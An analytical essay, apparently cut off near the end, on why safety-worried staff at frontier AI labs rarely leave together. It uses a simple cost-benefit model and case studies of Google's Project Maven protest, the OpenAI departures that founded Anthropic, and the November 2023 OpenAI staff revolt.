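# Why AI safety concerns have rarely produced coordinated employee exit at frontier labs

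## What a coordinated exit is and why one would be expected

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many people who work at them think the technology could end in catastrophe. Since 2018 some have resigned, almost all of them individually, over what their employer was building or whom it was building for.

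In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher four months into a job at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as intended), publicly agreed with him about that belief while still working there. If people in Hubinger's position believe this, and if labs depend on them, one might expect a group of them to walk out at some point. The closest recorded case is from November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, but they did so to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired.

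### Five kinds of action

A *coordinated exit* happens when several employees leave together, or credibly threaten to, for a shared stated reason. The group that quit OpenAI to found Anthropic is the usual example at a frontier lab. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, compares that group to the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor.

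In a *serial exit*, employees leave separately but for similar reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) were still there. He said nobody had coordinated the departures.

A *petition* asks for something without putting anyone's job at risk. In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

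*Internal pressure* means trying to change a decision from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Google's chief scientist over a Pentagon contract, then messaging the chief executive, and resigning only after Google had signed.

A *conditional resignation pledge* is a promise to leave or stop work if a named event happens or if enough colleagues promise the same. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one in which researchers would pause work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at every frontier lab also signed. Such a pledge becomes a coordinated exit once it has enough signatures for the employer to take it seriously.

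Departures are not a coordinated exit just because they happen close together. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left three labs. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* lists a safety researcher at Anthropic who felt pressure to set aside what mattered most, an OpenAI scientist who objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and two co-founders of xAI who said friendly goodbyes. They had no common demand, and their reasons were hardly similar enough to count as a serial exit.

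### Why a group might move a lab

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the standard account of AI workers' power over their employers. It uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns, including the 2018 letter in which 3,000 Google employees opposed a Pentagon project that the company then declined to renew. He credited the successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. Managers made similar points at the time, and the paper opens with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advising researchers to "vote with their feet".

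Scarce expertise makes departures slow to repair. The Brookings essay reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more. Colleagues can usually cover for one such person who leaves, but when a whole team leaves, nobody remains to teach the replacements, and the lab loses months that matter in its race with competitors. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) adds that models now change so fast that a new one may arrive before a recruit has learned the old one.

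Both accounts come from people with reasons to rate the workers' power highly. The Brookings author invests in AI companies and spoke mostly to their staff, and Steinhorn's sources were organising a union at DeepMind's London office. The organisers want to act soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable, so the workers' leverage may be real but shrinking.

Public attention is the third channel, and a single resignation can attract a lot of it. Coxon's post had passed 115 million views by the day of his interview with Axios, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk that grew further when the labs' chief executives called for a slowdown. It is hard to say how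 much of that surge Coxon caused, since the executives were adding to it within days.

A second case is easier to interpret. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published the employment contract, which barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend that clause. One person resigning publicly can therefore win a concession, but this one was minor for the company, and the military work she objected to continued.

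A joint exit might also do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), written about American prosecutors who quit in protest that January, called every principled resignation an adverse selection because it leaves less conscientious people in charge. A joint exit would make that worse by removing the conscientious all at once. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that staff who want to build faster can leave too, and could take their skills to a competitor if their lab paused research, which gives the lab a reason never to pause.

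### The decision in simple form

Whether a worried employee leaves can be put as an inequality:

**q × B > C**

An employee leaves if qB is greater than C. Here q is how much their leaving raises the chance that the company changes course. B is the value they put on that change, measured by the most they would pay for it. C is the value of what they would lose by leaving, such as shares, salary, work they enjoy and perhaps a visa.

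In a hypothetical lab, fifty researchers know how to run the largest training runs. Each values a change of course at $10 million (B) and would lose $1 million by leaving (C).

If one of the fifty employees leaves alone, the chance of a change rises by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth $10,000 (0.001 × $10 million), but leaving costs $1 million. All fifty are in the same position, so none of them leaves.

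If all fifty leave together, the chance rises by 40 percentage points. That is worth $4 million to each of them and costs each $1 million. Each therefore gains a net $3 million, although nobody would gain by leaving alone.

Whether the fifty could manage it depends on how the lab responds to losses. Suppose it can cope with 49 departures but not with 50. Then a researcher who is sure the other 49 will leave should go too, because the last departure is worth nearly the whole $4 million. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the others will leave, the expected gain is $800,000 and staying is the better bet. Leaving is the better bet only if that chance is above one in four. So people who all want to leave may all stay, because each doubts that the others will go.

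Suppose instead that every departure adds the same amount, 0.8 percentage points. Each one is then worth $80,000 to the person who leaves, however many others go. Even someone certain that the other 49 will leave does better by staying and letting them bear the cost, so trust does not solve this version. A pledge that binds only when all fifty have signed might work, since each signature then decides whether the pledge takes effect, but the signers would still be tempted to break it when the time came to leave.

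The arithmetic also suggests who leaves alone. At a tenth of a percentage point, B would have to exceed $1 billion before a lone exit was worthwhile. Some people may value the change that highly. Others leave for a reason that doesn't depend on q. Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to work for Google, and for someone in that state leaving is a small sacrifice or a relief. People reach that point at different times, so they resign separately.

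Workers disagree about the size of q. Under the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges lab staff to quit, one commenter objected that the author should consider how little a few workers could change. The reply was that press coverage alone would make the effect large. B is also disputed. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" said that no lab can slow down alone under competitive pressure, a situation Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An employee who accepts this may expect little good from changing one company's course, which makes B small however frightened they are.

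*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares or boycotting a company with staying and pressing it to behave better. In its model, staying and pressing gives the socially best outcome if most investors care even slightly about the social outcome, while leaving does so only if everyone cares a great deal. The working-paper version also shows that an individual's incentive to join an exit need not match what is good for society. These results apply only partly to employees, because shareholders can vote and employees mostly cannot. If employees have less influence from inside, they have more reason to consider leaving than the investors in the model.

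### Eight explanations and how to test them

Several things could keep the left side of the inequality small, keep the right side large, or stop people from acting together even when the left side exceeds the right. Each row below gives one explanation and the evidence that would bear on it.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff disagree about the risk, and too few think it grave enough to act on. | Those who stayed said at the time that they doubted the danger. | Those who stayed said that they shared the fear. |
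| Worried staff doubt that leaving helps, because rivals or replacements would carry on. | They gave this reason while still employed, and kept to it when leaving became cheap. | They left once money or a job offer made it easy. |
| Leaving would forfeit too much in shares. | Departures cluster after shares vest (become the employee's to keep) or after a tender offer (an arranged sale of staff shares). | People left before vesting, or stayed long after they could afford to go. |
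| Rapid hiring turned the safety-minded into a minority. | Early joiners left, and later hires did not follow. | Joint exits were just as rare when the labs were small. |
| Red lines, the acts staff say they will not accept, are too vague to trigger anything. | Colleagues argued over whether an event had crossed the line. | A plain breach occurred and people stayed. |
| No outside offer, meaning a job or funding for a new company, was open to a whole group. | Joint exits happened where such an offer existed. | A group had an offer and turned it down. |
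| Exit agreements kept leavers from telling colleagues why they went. | Leavers were silent, then spoke when the company released them. | Exits stayed solitary after the restrictions ended. |
| Milder pressure, such as letters and union drives, was available and cheaper. | The same people signed and stayed, and the company gave some ground. | The letters failed and the signers left together. |

Belfield foresaw two of these in 2020. He asked whether a larger AI community would be as united if its members had not all spent years at the same small conferences, and he noted that non-disclosure agreements limited what workers could say even after they left.

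Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, which takes six months there. His case shows that the prospect of forfeiting equity does not keep everyone from leaving, but a single case rarely settles the question. He had been there four months, and someone with years of grants still to come faces a different financial decision. Axios also noted that earlier safety resigners, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and presumably kept their stock, which better fits the explanation that unvested equity discourages people from leaving.

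Employees who stay at a lab may still be worried about safety. *Quitting in Protest* formally models how American civil servants respond to a president whose policies they dislike. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while the most committed may stay in the hope of shaping policy under the next president. If lab staff behave similarly, the most worried could be among the last to leave. The comparison is loose because civil servants know when the next election is, and AI researchers have no such date to wait for.

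### Limits of the evidence

It is hard to know why employees leave or stay, because they give reasons that suit them. A resignation letter may leave out a quarrel with a manager or a better offer elsewhere, and an employee who stays for the money has little reason to say so. Statements made at the time are better evidence than later recollections, which a new employer or a public reputation could influence.

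The people who speak are also a selected group. Those who leave with a grievance and a following get heard, while those bound by a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) may say nothing. Some people sign petitions anonymously, so outsiders can't check whether they later left. In the copy of the July 2026 list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Surveys help little. Belfield cites a small 2019 survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful to society, against 5% of all tech workers, but it did not ask whether anyone had left together with others.

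There are also very few cases to study, with only one near-unanimous threat to leave, one group departure that founded a rival, and a few dozen individual exits. Most of these episodes will fit several of the eight explanations. It is therefore easier to rule out an explanation, or show that it is insufficient alone, than to measure how much each one contributed.

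## 2018 to 2021: resignations at Google over Project Maven and the OpenAI group that founded Anthropic

The first large staff protest at a major AI developer took place at Google in 2018, over military work rather than the fear that AI might escape human control. Within a few months, some employees signed a petition against the Project Maven contract and some resigned over it, so the case allows an early comparison of how many employees objected and how many left.

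### The Maven contract

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in drone footage so that Air Force analysts could find targets faster. Google won part of the work in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, which helped hide Google's involvement. Many employees first heard of it in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) broke the story in March.

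Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Google's sales team put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The team also saw Maven as a step towards a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google therefore had little current income at stake in 2018 but expected much more business. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud unit's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media".

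### Signatures and resignations

The New York Times reported that by early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull the company out of Maven and promise that it would never build "warfare technology". The signers were just under 5% of the workforce, according to Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018). In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures and that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest.

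Gizmodo called the Project Maven departures the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many of those who left wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues gathered in an internal document. Some objected to AI in drone warfare. Others complained that executives had stopped listening, or mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. Gizmodo reported no agreed departure date or joint ultimatum, so the episode falls somewhere between a serial and a coordinated exit.

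With nearly 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations, there were about 330 signatures for each resignation. The number of resignations is uncertain, because Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". If that meant three dozen, there were about 110 signatures for each resignation. Newser's percentage implies a workforce of more than 62,000, so if a dozen resigned, that was roughly one employee in 5,000.

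The ratio of signatures to resignations probably overstates the gap between conviction and action. Signing was easy, and many signers may never have thought the contract worth quitting over. Google also gave way within weeks of the first resignations, so employees who were still deciding no longer had that reason to leave. But even with ten times as many resignations, there would have been more than thirty signatures for each one.

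The difficulty of organising explains only part of this. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Belfield credits them with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. The issue was different and affected more people directly, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, Google's staff could evidently act together in their thousands when it meant stopping work for a day, but very few would give up their jobs.

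### What Google conceded

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Six days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but he said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. In October Google also withdrew from bidding for the $10 billion cloud contract.

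It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Google defended the contract for two months after the petition began and backed down soon after employees started to resign, which suggests that the resignations had some effect. But more than 700 academics had also written to the company, and The Intercept published the leaked emails the day before Greene's announcement.

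Threats could work without anyone resigning. In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centres of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The university wanted the collaboration, and the signers could withhold it with little sacrifice. Most lab employees have no threat that would require so little of them.

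The Pentagon continued Maven after Google left. It had allocated another $100 million to the programme a month after the story broke. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a Google senior vice-president, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google had argued during the dispute that it supplied only open-source software, which the military could use with or without its help.

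Several of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that Google in particular should stay out of military work, so for them the non-renewal of the Maven contract was a real success, whichever company took over the work. An employee who fears a catastrophe from AI sees the same danger whichever company builds the system. The argument that a rival would carry on is therefore a stronger reason for that employee to stay than it was for the Maven protesters.

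Google removed its promise on weapons from its public principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the reporter that Google had responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. By 2026, when Google signed a new Pentagon contract over staff objections, organising there was harder than it had been in 2018.

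### The departure from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, two and a half years after the Maven protest, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the company well known. OpenAI added that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project.

Seven of those who left count as co-founders of Anthropic, including Dario's sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. The seven celebrated their last day at OpenAI on a video call, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*. Others left with them or soon after. By May 2021, at least nine OpenAI employees had joined the two Amodeis, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall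 Street Journal put the number at "nearly a dozen" besides the siblings in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. In total, therefore, between eleven and about thirteen people moved within roughly five months.

Nobody presented the departure as a protest at the time. OpenAI expected the new project to focus less on products and more on research. Amodei thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. Outsiders had little other information. The person who posted the announcement in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* asked whether anyone knew what the project was.

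A reason for the split became public the following May, when *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Later accounts put more weight on safety and then on trust. A Fortune profile of Amodei attributed the split partly to a worry that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In November 2026, several former employees told Fortune that the founders had thought OpenAI's leaders too careless about safety and too untrustworthy to control such a technology (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Amodei told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust (Business Today, 2026).

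The later explanations are somewhat less reliable because by 2026 Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors, and a founding story about safety helped sell its product. Its own staff knew its brand strategy as the "healthy alternative". But the reasons were not invented afterward. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies built around selling products from companies built for the public good, which would do safety research and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

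### The dispute over motive

Hagey and Jin, who interviewed people at both companies, describe years of quarrels over power and credit as well as the disagreement about safety. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on condition that two other leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei and his sister later kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, which they denied.

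Part of OpenAI's account is that the disagreement was never about who cared more about safety. Brockman traced it to an argument in 2016, when he wanted to tell the whole American public how powerful AI might become and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. When Amodei left, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of both research and products and described the reorganisation as a way to integrate safety with both. Altman called safety a company-wide priority.

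Altman also went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These terms concerned authority and personalities, and on their face they support the view that the split was a power struggle. But someone who thought safety depended on who made the decisions would likely have set similar terms. A promise about safety from Altman would have done little to reassure Amodei, who no longer believed Altman's promises. The quarrel and the concern for safety were probably too entangled for anyone, including the people involved, to say which caused the departure.

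### Why this group could leave together

Amodei had thought about quitting OpenAI in 2017, when Brockman floated the idea of selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei considered the idea close to treason, but he stayed until 2020, when about a dozen people were ready to leave with him.

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic already knew and trusted each other. Anthropic (2021) listed its team's earlier research, including work on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Dario and Daniela Amodei had lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Karnofsky married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. Colleagues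 called Dario's circle "the pandas". Members of a group this close have less reason to doubt that the others will really leave, and Daniela led the exit negotiations for all of them.

They also raised money quickly. In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Semafor later noted reports that Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind chief who once advised researchers to vote with their feet, had been an early investor. A second round of $580 million followed in April 2022, when the company had about 40 employees. The founders may have left before the money was certain, since the first announcement came five months after the departures, but people with their record and contacts could reasonably expect to raise it.

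Anthropic's founders gave up less money by leaving OpenAI than later employees would have. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product only months before, and its shares were worth a small fraction of what they became. By early 2026, investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $300 billion. The founders also received shares in Anthropic, which closed its first day on the stock market in November 2026 at about $1.76 trillion. In hindsight they lost nothing financially by leaving, although nobody could have counted on that in 2020.

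A new company also changes the decision described by qB > C. Most of the benefit came from what the founders could do outside OpenAI, so it mattered little to them how much their departure raised the chance that OpenAI would change course (q). Their colleagues also had less reason to stay and let others make the sacrifice, because those who stayed would miss out on jobs and shares in the new company. Leaving together was then largely a matter of recruitment, which technology companies do well.

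### Safety exit or rival company

On the first reading, the departure from OpenAI was the only coordinated safety exit from a frontier lab. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the founders started the company to do safety research. They also showed some restraint when it was commercially costly. Singh describes a debate in the summer of 2022 over whether to release Claude, the company's chatbot, which already worked. Amodei held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March.

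On the second reading, a group of senior people fell out with their bosses and started a competitor. Anthropic's launch statement promised research on large AI systems that would need a great deal of computing, which building a frontier lab also requires. Its seven founders are still there and arranged to hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both labs, accused them of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Anthropic replies that a careful company can set a standard its rivals must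 match, and many safety-minded employees elsewhere accept this argument.

The OpenAI group that founded Anthropic meets the definition of a coordinated exit, and there is good evidence that safety was one of its reasons for leaving. But the exit put little pressure on OpenAI. The group made no public demand, and OpenAI kept its commercial direction while losing some of the people most likely to object to it. The exit is a useful model for employees who want to build AI under different management and have a dozen trusted colleagues and a willing investor, but it offers little to those who want to stop a lab from doing something dangerous.

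## November 2023: nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. They got most of what they wanted in less than two days. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI three years earlier without demanding anything of it. No other frontier lab has faced a threat on the scale of the 2023 one, so it is the best evidence of what it takes for a lab's staff to act together. If the board fired Altman over safety, the staff united against a safety decision.

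A non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Most directors were independent and held no shares in the company. By November 2023 resignations had reduced the board to six people, including Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, so the other four could remove both.

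### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's four other directors fired Altman and took the chairmanship from Brockman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement that day, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had meant to keep as president, quit that evening. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

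On Saturday night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly posted messages of support for Altman, many of them just a heart. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* called it "the night of a hundred hearts". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received almost no warning of the dismissal. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported from documents shown in court that by Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that departing staff could join.

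Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate his return. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. They also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft and promised a job there to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a copy of a Wired story.

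Their letter came out on Monday 20 November. Early reports put the number of signatures at nearly 500 (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*) or just over 500 (Fortune (2023)). Later that day the Sun Journal reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. By the end of Monday the count was 747 of 770 (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

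The three directors who had not signed held out for another day. The Irish Times reported that they were prepared to test whether employees would quit, while OpenAI's investors explored ways to sue them. The newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that Shear, two days into the job, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, the board agreed to take Altman back.

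### What the signers demanded

The signers wanted all the current directors to resign, and they wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. According to the text that Money Central reprinted, their suggestions for the new seats were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

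The threat was less firm than the headlines implied. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new unit at Microsoft, which had assured them of positions. They then wrote "We will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The letter set no date and left each signer free to decide later whether to leave.

Most of the letter dealt with the board's conduct. The signers complained that the directors had never produced evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati within two days. They also wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (askhoma, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*). A director whose duty is to humanity could defend that remark, but it gave employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company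 a strong reason to sign.

Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but neither returned to the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Taylor became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

### Why they signed

The 97% of staff who signed the letter to bring Altman back included Murati and Sutskever, who had both complained to the board about him before his dismissal, so signing did not necessarily show confidence in him. In 2026, Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had not always been truthful with her, had undermined her in her job and had set executives against one another (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had written the other directors a long memo accusing Altman of "a consistent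 pattern of lying".

Sutskever told the court that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his change of side "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave a similar reason for signing the letter. She expected that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to take safety seriously. Her testimony appears in SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider article.

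Their reasoning helps explain why the number of signatures rose so fast. Once several hundred people had threatened to leave, OpenAI would collapse unless the board gave in. Employees who cared little for Altman but wanted the company to survive then had a reason to sign, and each new signature strengthened that reason for those who had not.

Employees also felt real loyalty. The staff's motto that week was "OpenAI is nothing without its people" (Fortune (2024)). But the motto praised the staff, and people could share it without having any opinion of Altman. He and Brockman also tried to keep people on their side. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

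The lack of an explanation angered people who might otherwise have waited. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, said its handling of the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust", and he made investigating it one of his first tasks, according to PYMNTS. Nadella could not get a clear reason from the directors either. On Monday morning, employees had one vague sentence from the board about candour, while colleagues they had worked with for years were resigning. Given that evidence, it was reasonable to sign, whatever the truth about Altman.

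Some employees signed because others had. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* reports that several current and former employees told Business Insider a few weeks later that they had felt pressure to sign. In the forum thread *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter, who admitted to having no data, pointed out that if Altman came back, those who had refused would be on a short public list of people who didn't like the boss. By Monday night, at most 23 employees had not signed. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an interest in believing this, since it made the revolt look less like a judgement on her own decision, but the interviews support it.

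Employees also had money at stake. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer in which the venture firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the start of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a brief summary of the Business Insider article, puts typical equity packages at $2 million over four years and starting salaries at around $300,000. If those second-hand figures are roughly right, a typical package was worth more than six years of starting salary.

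The threatened sale also reduced the cost of leaving. An employee who quits normally gives up shares that would have kept their value, but these shares were about to lose much of their value anyway. In the earlier example of fifty researchers, if each one's loss falls from $1 million to $100,000, leaving is worthwhile with a one-in-forty chance that the others leave too, instead of one in four.

Leaving would still have hurt the signers, because the sale would also have fallen through if everyone had moved to Microsoft. They could protect their money only if the threat worked and nobody had to leave. It did, and the sale went ahead after Altman returned.

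Each of these motives was a reason to sign, so the letter alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Money probably explains the breadth of the revolt better than the other motives. Admiration for Altman and views about the mission must have varied among 770 people, but most of those with shares to sell had the same interest in the sale. Money does less to explain the first resignations, on the Friday night, when people quit before anyone had promised them new jobs.

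### The job offer that few wanted

Many of the signers did not want to work for Microsoft. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), the employees who spoke to Business Insider thought the company was bureaucratic and slow, and expected to lose money by moving. One former employee called the plan a bluff. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but some doubted it would.

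Microsoft's offer was unattractive, but it still helped convince the board that staff might leave. Toner, one of the directors who had to judge whether they would go, testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. She could have blamed the board's defeat on Altman alone, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate Microsoft's part in it.

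The directors also didn't need to believe all 747 signers. Even if only one in five had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 150 people at once, probably including most of its leaders. The board never tested the threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. Some would surely have gone to rivals, which were already recruiting. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs. But moving to another company would have scattered the staff among new colleagues and different systems. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers OpenAI used, so a whole team could have continued much the same work there.

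Microsoft made the offer to protect itself. It had put $13 billion into OpenAI and sold products built on OpenAI's models. Nadella told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He also testified that Microsoft finished the legal work for the new subsidiary within 24 hours and estimated that hiring Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion (The American Bazaar).

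OpenAI's staff were angry before Microsoft made its public offer, but the offer let them turn that anger into a threat the board had to take seriously. The hearts on Saturday night came before the offer, and Nadella said he made it because employees were already planning to leave. Murati testified that employees organised the letter themselves, without Microsoft, according to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*.

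The two earlier episodes fit this pattern. Anthropic's founders had their own company to go to. Nobody offered the Maven protesters at Google a place to go together, and very few of them resigned. Three cases can't establish a rule, and these differ in other ways, but an offer open to the whole group is one of the few things the two OpenAI cases share and the Google case lacks.

### Whether the board acted on safety

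At the time, hardly anyone involved described the chief executive's dismissal as a dispute about safety. This weakens a common reading of that week, in which a board devoted to safety fired a reckless chief executive and the staff overruled it to protect their shares. If that reading were right, the episode would be strong evidence that lab employees will not put safety first.

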